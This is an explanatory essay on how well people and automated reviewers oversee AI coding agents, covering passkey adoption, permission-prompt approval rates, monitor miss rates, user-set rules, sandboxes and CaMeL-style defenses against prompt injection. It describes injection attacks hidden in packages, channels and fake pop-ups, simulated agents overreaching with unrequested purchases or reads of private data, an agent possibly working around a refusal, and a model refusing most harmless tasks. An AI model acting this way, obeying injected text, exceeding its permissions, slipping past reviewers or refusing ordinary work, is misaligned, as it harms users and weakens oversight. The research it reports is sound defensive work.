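Employers can require stronger sign-in but often don't. In the FIDO Alliance survey of 1,400 people who help decide how staff sign in, 68% said their organisation had deployed passkeys or was deploying or testing them. But 57% said most of their employees still signed in each day with a method that phishers can defeat. The most common of these methods was a password plus an authenticator app (28%), while 11% used only a password. Passkeys were the main method at 30%.

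No single reason stood out among organisations that hadn't gone fully passwordless. Some thought passwords with a second proof were good enough (16%), and equal shares worried about older systems or about restoring access. Among those that had trouble getting employees to agree, a third expected or were seeing active resistance, but only 8% had delayed the change because of it.

Few consumer companies force users to switch to passkeys either. Muncaster mentions one exception, LY Corporation, which has set a deadline of spring 2027 for users of Yahoo Japan. Dashlane wants more companies to require passkeys, or at least make them the default. It would benefit, since it sells software that stores passkeys, but its data support the view that offering passkeys alongside passwords leads to slow adoption.

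### People who can't comply

Stricter requirements also create problems for people who can't easily use the safer option. GitHub acknowledges that some developers have no phone or don't control the software on the computer they use. It still accepts texted codes for people who can't use anything else, but receiving them also requires a phone. A student who shares a school computer and has no phone could keep using a password while 2FA was optional, but once it is required, the student needs some other device, such as a security key, or loses the account.

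Passkeys have a similar problem with shared computers, because a passkey normally belongs to one person's device. Of the organisations in the FIDO Alliance survey that had technical or recovery concerns, 39% named shared devices, such as kiosks and the terminals used by shop or hospital staff. In the same survey, 89% of organisations were confident they could restore access after an employee lost a passkey. An employer can do this fairly easily, because a manager can confirm the employee's identity. A website with millions of users has to rely on backup codes, old devices or an email address instead.

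## Do people check what an AI agent asks them to approve?

GitHub could enforce 2FA because it could check whether users had set it up. The maker of an AI agent can force users to answer a permission prompt but can't make them read it. The protection therefore depends on whether users check the request in the few seconds before they click.

Claude Code users approve almost everything the agent asks to do. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The reported refusal rate more than halved, and neither report explains why. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

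### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may be right, but the rate can't prove it, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests were dangerous, a user who checked every request and refused only those 10 would still approve 99%.

| Reviewer | Harmless requests approved (of 990) | Dangerous requests approved (of 10) | Overall approval rate |
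| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Spots every dangerous request | 990 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Spots two in ten | 990 | 8 | 99.8% |
| Approves everything | 990 | 10 | 100% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | About 960 | About 10 | 97.0% |

A reviewer could approve 97% of requests, as Claude Code's users do, and offer almost no protection, while a perfect reviewer would approve even more. The useful number is the approval rate for dangerous requests alone, which researchers can measure only if they know in advance which requests are dangerous.

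Anthropic's other comparison, between plans and individual steps, is more suggestive. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. People may well read plans more closely, since they are in ordinary language and a bad one can waste an afternoon. But a plan contains many decisions. Someone who would object to 3% of individual steps would object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). The gap could therefore appear even if people checked both equally carefully.

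People who reject a plan may also be worried about the quality of the work rather than safety. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, which may partly be because agents misunderstand tasks more often than they try to delete things.

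### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

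The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

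The right-hand column matters to anyone considering both safeguards. If each command had needed approval from the reviewer and then the tester, the testers would have stopped 6 of the 116 that the reviewer let through, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which were apparently harder for people to catch too. Six is a small number, though, and another sample might give two or twelve.

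Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so the late group may have included more testers who were careless from the start. After 50 prompts, testers refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind.

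Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, however. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so a design that kept them as alert as they were at the start would still have let most of those commands through. Nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look for anything, whereas the students in the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues knew what to reject and at first turned down 87% of risky apps.

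The testers also had very little reason to read the prompts carefully. By the earlier break-even rule, reading a prompt is worth the time only if the reader could lose something, and the testers had nothing to lose in a throwaway environment. They may also have assumed, correctly, that the people running the study wouldn't let them do any damage. A developer guarding a company's database would probably catch more than 13.6%. It's hard to guess how much more, because the test was easier than real life in some ways, since the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew that someone was evaluating them.

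Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result in the announcement that made automated review the default for most subscribers. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which makes the result more credible, but the announcement doesn't list the commands or give the number of harmless prompts the testers refused. Without that number, readers can't tell how many of the 143 refusals came from people who had spotted the danger. The comparison also depends on which dangers Anthropic chose. Its March report includes a harder set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the automated reviewer missed 17% of them. Some of the 52 were found because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch such actions in their own work.

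Anthropic also tried to check the result against real use. It had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those under automated review included harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. This fits the experiment, but users had chosen their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they work on systems where any mistake is serious.

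The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted the main point, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. Willison also noted that the automated reviewer still let through 11% of the commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material the agent reads. The 75-point gap between people and the reviewer is probably too large for the testers' lack of interest alone to explain. There is good evidence that unprompted, uninterested people miss most dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about how a worried owner would do.

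### When people know there is something to find

People do much better when their stated job is to catch dangers. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player missed about a third of the threats. Just over 35% of players caught every threat, but only about 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

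Wauters points out that roughly 34% of the commands in the game were threats, while threats are rare in real work. Players had also chosen to play a security game. They still missed 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, a category that includes a command to delete every file on the machine.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better approval prompt helps when a single request doesn't reveal the harm. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so even someone who reads the prompt with perfect attention can approve something they had forbidden.

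Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of the prompt. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added details such as the exact file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third, plus a sentence connecting them, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

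| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence added another 8 points, which could be chance because only 20 people used each version. When the harm depended on how several earlier steps combined, users approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each of the last two versions. The best prompt took users twice as long as the plain one, and they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe.

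Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests with a plain prompt, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. A likely explanation is that the volunteers were looking for dangers while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Real users, like Anthropic's testers, are trying to get something done, though they have more to lose.

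### Rules that mostly say "ask"

If people are bad at judging requests one by one, they might do better by deciding in advance what to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who didn't work in the software industry.

Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of inbox tasks, a trip to the airport and wrapping up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the tasks, such as booking the airport ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning nobody had asked for them. The assistant tried to call the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

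One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first chose whether to allow, be asked about or never allow each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. All other actions ran automatically.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Set their own rules |
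| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who set rules blocked the least. After adjusting for the action and its order, Yan estimated that their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than under action-by-action approval and 14.5 points lower than under automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yan later added participants to the rules group without random assignment, but the original randomly assigned sample gave a similar result.

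The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 overreach actions ran under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable for spending, because a person who never allows it can't get the airport ride, and one who always allows it gets the lounge pass too. But 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where both actions were overreach. "Never" would have blocked nothing they needed, though they couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

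It is less clear why the rules group approved so many requests when asked. People who distrusted the assistant may have set "never" and so not seen the prompts, leaving more trusting people to answer them. That can't account for the whole difference, because even counting the actions that "never" rules stopped, 60% of the 245 overreach actions went ahead, compared with 40% among people asked to approve every action. Fatigue doesn't explain it, because the rules group saw fewer prompts. Setting rules may have made people feel they were already protected, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

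In the automated review group, the model flagged all seven overreach actions but left the decision to participants, who approved 46% of them. If the system had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed, including the ride. Claude Code's reviewer does block what it flags, so the 54% of overreach stopped in this group is weak evidence of how well that reviewer works.

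Overreach in this study also wasn't necessarily harmful. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, and many travellers would welcome it. Without that action, approval was 32% for people who decided everything, 40% under automated review and 61% in the rules group, so the pattern holds. Participants' own money and messages weren't at stake, and people might be quicker to protect a real bank account.

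The participants' earlier answers are better evidence of a gap between principle and practice. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them whether an assistant should ever take certain actions the user hadn't requested. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never", later chose "ask" for that category, and then faced the same action in a prompt. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or approved without thinking about it. All three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably.

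People may find narrower rules easier to commit to. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system that lets people permanently allow an action within certain limits. Its 16 participants chose these limited permissions in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% for the usual unlimited "always allow". Rules they had already set covered 41.9% of the agent's actions without another prompt. In a questionnaire beforehand, 13 of the 16 had said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. So people will set limits if the limits are easy to set, though how often they choose limits doesn't measure how much harm the limits prevent.

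People also have trouble judging what an agent needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), about 200 people decided which personal data an assistant could share to complete various tasks. Some requests were for data the task didn't require, and the researchers had warned participants that this could happen. Participants shared such data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and refused about 62% of the time when they realised it wasn't. They were more cautious with very sensitive data, withholding social security numbers in 46% of cases where the task needed them. That caution protects the most valuable data, but it depends on how private the data is, not on whether the agent needs it.

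### What developers say about their own habits

Experiments with strangers' files don't settle how people behave in their own work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about this in summer 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. Some look at only one part, such as the file the request names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). About a fifth approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, tired of clicking every ten seconds, said the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster. Another worried about permissions at first but said the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring."

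People say they check requests more carefully when the stakes are higher. About three-quarters (76.6%) report doing so for requests that involve writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% for unexpected requests. Interviewees were less careful in a sandbox or under a deadline. One who had three hours to deliver something described reading nothing at all. Being less careful in a sandbox is reasonable because the risk is lower there, but a deadline doesn't reduce the risk.

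Many also named things they would never allow:

| Request | Would never grant it |
| :--- | ---: |
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Administrator (root or `sudo`) access | 56.1% |
| Deletion | 23.4% |

People may not always keep to these limits. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but an agent can expose a password file just by reading it. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 21% said they often approve requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without looking closely. The two surveys reached different people, so the 21% may come from the minority who have no such limit. Someone who would refuse a request to "read your passwords" might also approve a command that does the same thing less openly.

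Salerno and colleagues' own survey shows how imprecise self-reports can be. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, but 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Similarly, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agent was doing, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that it was doing what it claimed. The researchers warn that people may not remember their behaviour accurately, and that volunteers may hold stronger views on permissions than most. The 47.7% who said they read carefully are not directly comparable with the 13.6% who caught a dangerous command in Anthropic's test, because they were different people in very different situations. Some careful readers may also fail to recognise a danger.

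People who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code feels like checking all of the agent's work, but a command that sends a file to a stranger leaves no trace in the code.

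Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report more care either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users probably hear more stories and face more prompts, but the difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types of action. These answers don't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But they give no more reason to expect stories alone to change habits than the collapse of FTX did, after which most people who had heard the news left their coins where they were.

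### Where a person's approval adds protection

A person can stop a harmful action only if the approval prompt shows that it is harmful. Deleting a home directory is easy to recognise. Willison describes a harder case, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and sends out the user's data. The prompt would show an ordinary-looking setup command, and a careful developer might well approve it. For this sort of attack, Willison prefers to limit what the agent can reach.

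Reading every prompt carefully also takes a lot of time. In an invented example, a developer answers 100 prompts a day, and one dangerous request appears every 100 working days. Spending 30 seconds on each prompt takes 50 minutes a day, or about 83 hours for each dangerous request, which costs $5,000 at $60 an hour. If careful reading catches three in four dangerous requests, it is worth the cost only when such a request would cause more than about $6,700 in damage. If a filter cut the prompts to the five riskiest a day without dropping the dangerous one, reading them would take about four hours for each dangerous request, and the break-even damage would fall to about $330.

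The 75% is optimistic because it comes from Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, tested on people who saw an unsafe request every other time. Showing fewer prompts isn't enough by itself. In Yan's study, participants under automated review saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and still approved nearly half of the overreach. Their prompts described the action neutrally and didn't explain why the model had flagged it. A prompt with the words "you didn't ask for this" might have done better, but Yan didn't test one.

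Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable route or a way around the refusal. Agents normally try another approach after a refusal, and users often want that. But someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file probably also objects to it getting the password some other way, and denying one command doesn't tell the agent that.

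Some people let the agent run and check the result afterwards. This makes sense for a code edit, which they can undo, but not for a leaked password. Checking afterwards can also fail even when people put effort into it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Reviewers of agent-written code also become more lenient with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, though some of that rise could reflect better code or growing trust that the agents had earned.

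Experienced users still do some supervising. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues cite usage records showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Watching for the agent to go wrong may be a better use of attention than answering every prompt, if the user is watching when it happens and the action is slow enough to stop.

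In both reports, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, such as changes to production infrastructure. It conceded in the March report that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. Manual review seems sound for a developer who reads one command before it runs on a live database and knows what the command should look like. There is much less reason to prompt the same developer for every routine command, because they may have stopped reading by the time a dangerous one arrives.

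## When do people choose a slower, safer AI setup, and what cost will they bear?

Many Claude Code users no longer approve every command individually. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had at least once used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

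### How much protection users gave up

Most of these rules allow more than they seem to. The rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any command that starts with `python`, and a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so the rule allows almost everything. Anthropic puts the share with a rule like this at 43%, and another 5% allow any shell command. These seem to be shares of all users, which would mean that about 97% of the people who wrote a rule removed nearly all the protection that prompts gave them. If they are shares of the people who wrote a rule, about half did.

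The 62% is a weaker figure because it counts someone who once stopped prompts for `npm test` the same as someone who has worked in bypass mode for months. The 25% counts sessions, so it gives more weight to heavy users. It includes people who run the agent in a throwaway container, where bypass mode is reasonable, but leaves out people with a rule like the Python one, whose laptops are almost as exposed.

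According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share passes 40% by a user's 750th session. Some of the rise may come from differences between users rather than from experience. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent that much may have wanted more automation from the start.

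Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the two most common reasons for interrupting were mostly complaints about the work. Users most often wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The longest turns also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

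### Other agents, and companies compared with individuals

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model made these judgements from limited information, and Anthropic can't see any checks a customer makes later. People seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, perhaps because a complex task has too many steps to approve one by one.

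OpenAI's Codex offers a similar choice of settings, but there seem to be no public figures for how many people use each.

Anthropic's June figures don't separate company accounts from personal ones. By the break-even rule, companies should be more cautious than their employees, because employees lose time answering prompts, while the employer and its customers bear most of the damage if something goes wrong.

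The companies described in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) fit this pattern. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, considered it too dangerous to let engineers skip permission checks, although the engineers hated answering prompts. One engineer built a tool that sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person. Anthropic says that engineers at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, were moving towards bypass mode because they were tired of prompts, before Gusto adopted automated review.

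Staff at these companies still go back to slower checks for some work. A Gusto engineer verifies each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set automated review not to approve messages to other people. These examples show that some people will slow down when a mistake would affect live systems or other people, but they can't show what is typical, because they come from only three companies and Vorwerck was writing for Anthropic about satisfied customers.

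### What automated review costs

Automated review takes much less of the user's time than prompts, but it still adds some delay. In Claude Code, file reads and project edits skip the reviewing model, but most other actions, such as shell commands, must wait for a round trip to a server before they run. On some accounts, customers also pay for the text the reviewing model processes.

The reviewing model also blocks some harmless actions. Anthropic describes a two-stage design that makes the trade-off measurable. A fast first check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on two sets of dangerous actions.

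| | First check alone | Both stages |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic uses both stages, which together miss roughly three times as many dangerous actions as the first check alone but raise about a twentieth as many false alarms. Over 25,000 actions, the first check alone would block 2,125 harmless ones, while the full system would block 100. The company evidently thought users wouldn't put up with the stricter first check on its own.

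A wrongly blocked action usually causes little disruption, because the agent tries another way. But some blocks stop legitimate work, such as deploying to live systems or merging a code change that no person has approved. According to Anthropic, a user can clear many of these blocks by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. To approve a force-push, for example, the user has to say which branch the agent may overwrite. The approval normally covers one action.

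In Gusto's own analysis, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a blocked action, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that the reviewing model is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. If the model wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, the rate Anthropic measured on its own staff, a session with 26 actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10). Gusto's false-alarm rate may differ, but we can't tell from the 10% how many blocks were correct.

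### Sandboxes and restricted modes

A sandbox takes the most effort at the start. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. If setup takes three hours and adjustments take ten minutes a week, the total is under 12 hours in the first year, which may be less than a heavy user spends answering permission prompts. But the user has to put in the three hours before getting any benefit, the same obstacle that slows the adoption of passkeys.

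ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode reduces risk by removing features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that it protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that the AI follows them. The mode limits the connections through which a hijacked ChatGPT could send out the user's data. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The company says most users don't need it.

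People who want an agent give up a lot by choosing ChatGPT's safer setting. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off agent mode and deep research, and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. It doesn't affect Codex's network access, and hidden instructions can still distort an answer, for example if they are in a file the user uploads.

There seems to be no public figure for how many people use Lockdown Mode. Low use wouldn't be surprising, because it is an optional setting in a security menu, as 2FA was on GitHub and Gmail. Even a good figure would be hard to interpret, because people can turn the mode off for a single chat. They are most likely to do so when they want ChatGPT to use the web or connected apps, which is when the protection matters most.

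### Defences that lose tasks

Automated review tries to recognise bad actions. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, instead aims to make it impossible for hidden instructions to choose the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and message him about a meeting at 3pm.

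1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the channel, writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. A second model, which can't take any actions, reads the channel and returns an address.
3. An ordinary program runs the plan, records that the address came from an untrusted source, and checks the security rules before sending anything.

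A message in the channel telling the assistant to forward the company's files can at worst change the address, because it can't add a step to the plan. A rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would block that attack too, but it would also block the message even when the address really is Bob's.

The planning model also has to write its program without seeing what the agent will find. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 112 workplace tasks that a team of agents carried out together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without its security rules, so the full system would probably lower the success rate further.

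In a separate set of tests with hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. But the strongest models resisted most attacks even without CaMeL. Attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

This example uses invented values of $20 for each lost task and one attack in every 1,000 tasks. At the average loss of 21.6 points, CaMeL costs $4.32 per task and prevents about 0.000127 successful attacks per task, so it pays for itself only if a successful attack does more than about $34,000 of damage. With the stronger models' loss of 13.4 points and Fable 5's attack success rate, the threshold rises to about $180,000. For GPT-5.5, no amount of damage would justify using CaMeL. These thresholds are probably too high, since attackers who adapt to a model succeed more often than a fixed set of test attacks, and Peters-Gill and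 colleagues warn against taking GPT-5.5's result as general immunity.

The loss is greater when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for every screen that might appear, including cookie banners and failed clicks. The average plan had 41 actions and 40 branches, compared with about five actions and four branches in earlier tests with simpler tools. The best models kept at most 57% of their normal performance. Attackers could still use a fake cookie pop-up to steer the agent down one of the plan's own branches.

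CaMeL also uses more computing. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as the same task without a defence. *CausalArmor* (2026) calls the wider problem the "over-defense dilemma", in which always-on checks slow the agent down and make it fail harmless tasks.

Newer designs try to reduce these drawbacks. *CausalArmor* runs its compute-intensive check only when untrusted material, rather than the user's request, seems to be driving an action. A system by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole plan before any action runs. If an agent needs approval to disconnect a computer from a company's network, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only at that step, perhaps after a long analysis. The newer system would reject the plan at the start and ask for a better one, though it may also reject some safe plans. *CausalArmor*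 reports matching the speed and success rate of an undefended agent, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports near-perfect security without lost tasks for a design called RANDORI. In the same tests as RANDORI, turning on CaMeL's security rules blocked every attack but greatly reduced the number of tasks it completed. If the newer results hold up in everyday use, people may not have to give up much for this kind of protection.

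Safeguards inside the model can also reduce what users can do with it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks. The same model completed 69% of those tasks in runs without CaMeL, so either most of the refusals came from other runs or some were not final. A user whose agent refused ordinary work that often would have a strong reason to look for a less cautious one.

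### What people say they would pay

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people would pay or wait for a safer agent. The closest studies measure how much people would pay for privacy or for the agent itself.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical subscriptions, with the option to take neither. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers included sponsored content.

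Ruling out human review made a plan about 11.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and each extra dollar a month made it about one point less likely. Zou estimates from these effects that avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and avoiding training $2.97. The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, so people seem to want more protection when more is at stake.

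These figures probably overstate what people would pay. Nobody spent any money, and only 18% of Zou's respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the highest median price people would pay for any kind of AI agent was $8.99 a month, for help at work. It would be odd if people valued keeping human reviewers out of a chat more than an agent that does part of their job. The studies asked different people in different ways, but the comparison suggests the method affects the answer a good deal.

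In the same study, people who trusted AI more had higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee for an agent, but among those willing to pay, trust had no clear effect on the amount. A company selling a safer agent might therefore gain more by winning over people who wouldn't otherwise pay than by charging existing customers extra.

People came closer to paying for protection in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), where participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum. People who had chosen personalised AI bid more than those who hadn't, the opposite of what the theory predicted. But the label removed the risk completely, which no maker of an AI agent can honestly promise. People would presumably bid less for automated review that misses 11% of dangerous commands.

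Pressure to keep up may also make people less willing to accept a slower, safer setup. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played AI developers choosing between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove them towards the unsafe option. Their general attitude to risk had no significant effect. A programmer whose colleagues finish sooner in bypass mode could feel the same pressure, though the experiment didn't test users.

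### About 100 hours for each incident stopped

Without direct measurements, we can estimate what permission prompts cost for each dangerous request they stop. Suppose a developer answers 25,000 prompts a year and spends five seconds on each, or about 35 hours. If 1 in 10,000 requests is dangerous, the developer sees 2.5 dangerous requests a year. Catching 13.6% of them, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment, would stop 0.34 a year. The developer would therefore spend about 102 hours on prompts for each dangerous request stopped, which comes to $6,100 at $60 an hour.

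The 25,000 is plausible for a regular user. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, or about 1,000 hours a year, which would mean a prompt every two and a half minutes. The number of prompts doesn't affect the cost per incident, however, because more prompts bring more dangerous requests in the same proportion:

hours per incident stopped = t / (3,600 × d × r)

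Here t is the number of seconds spent on each prompt, d is the share of requests that are dangerous, and r is the share of those that the user catches.

| Assumption changed | t | d | r | Hours per incident stopped | Worthwhile if an incident costs more than |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | 5 s | 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | 102 | $6,100 |
| More dangerous requests | 5 s | 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | 10 | $610 |
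| Fewer dangerous requests | 5 s | 1 in 100,000 | 13.6% | 1,021 | $61,000 |
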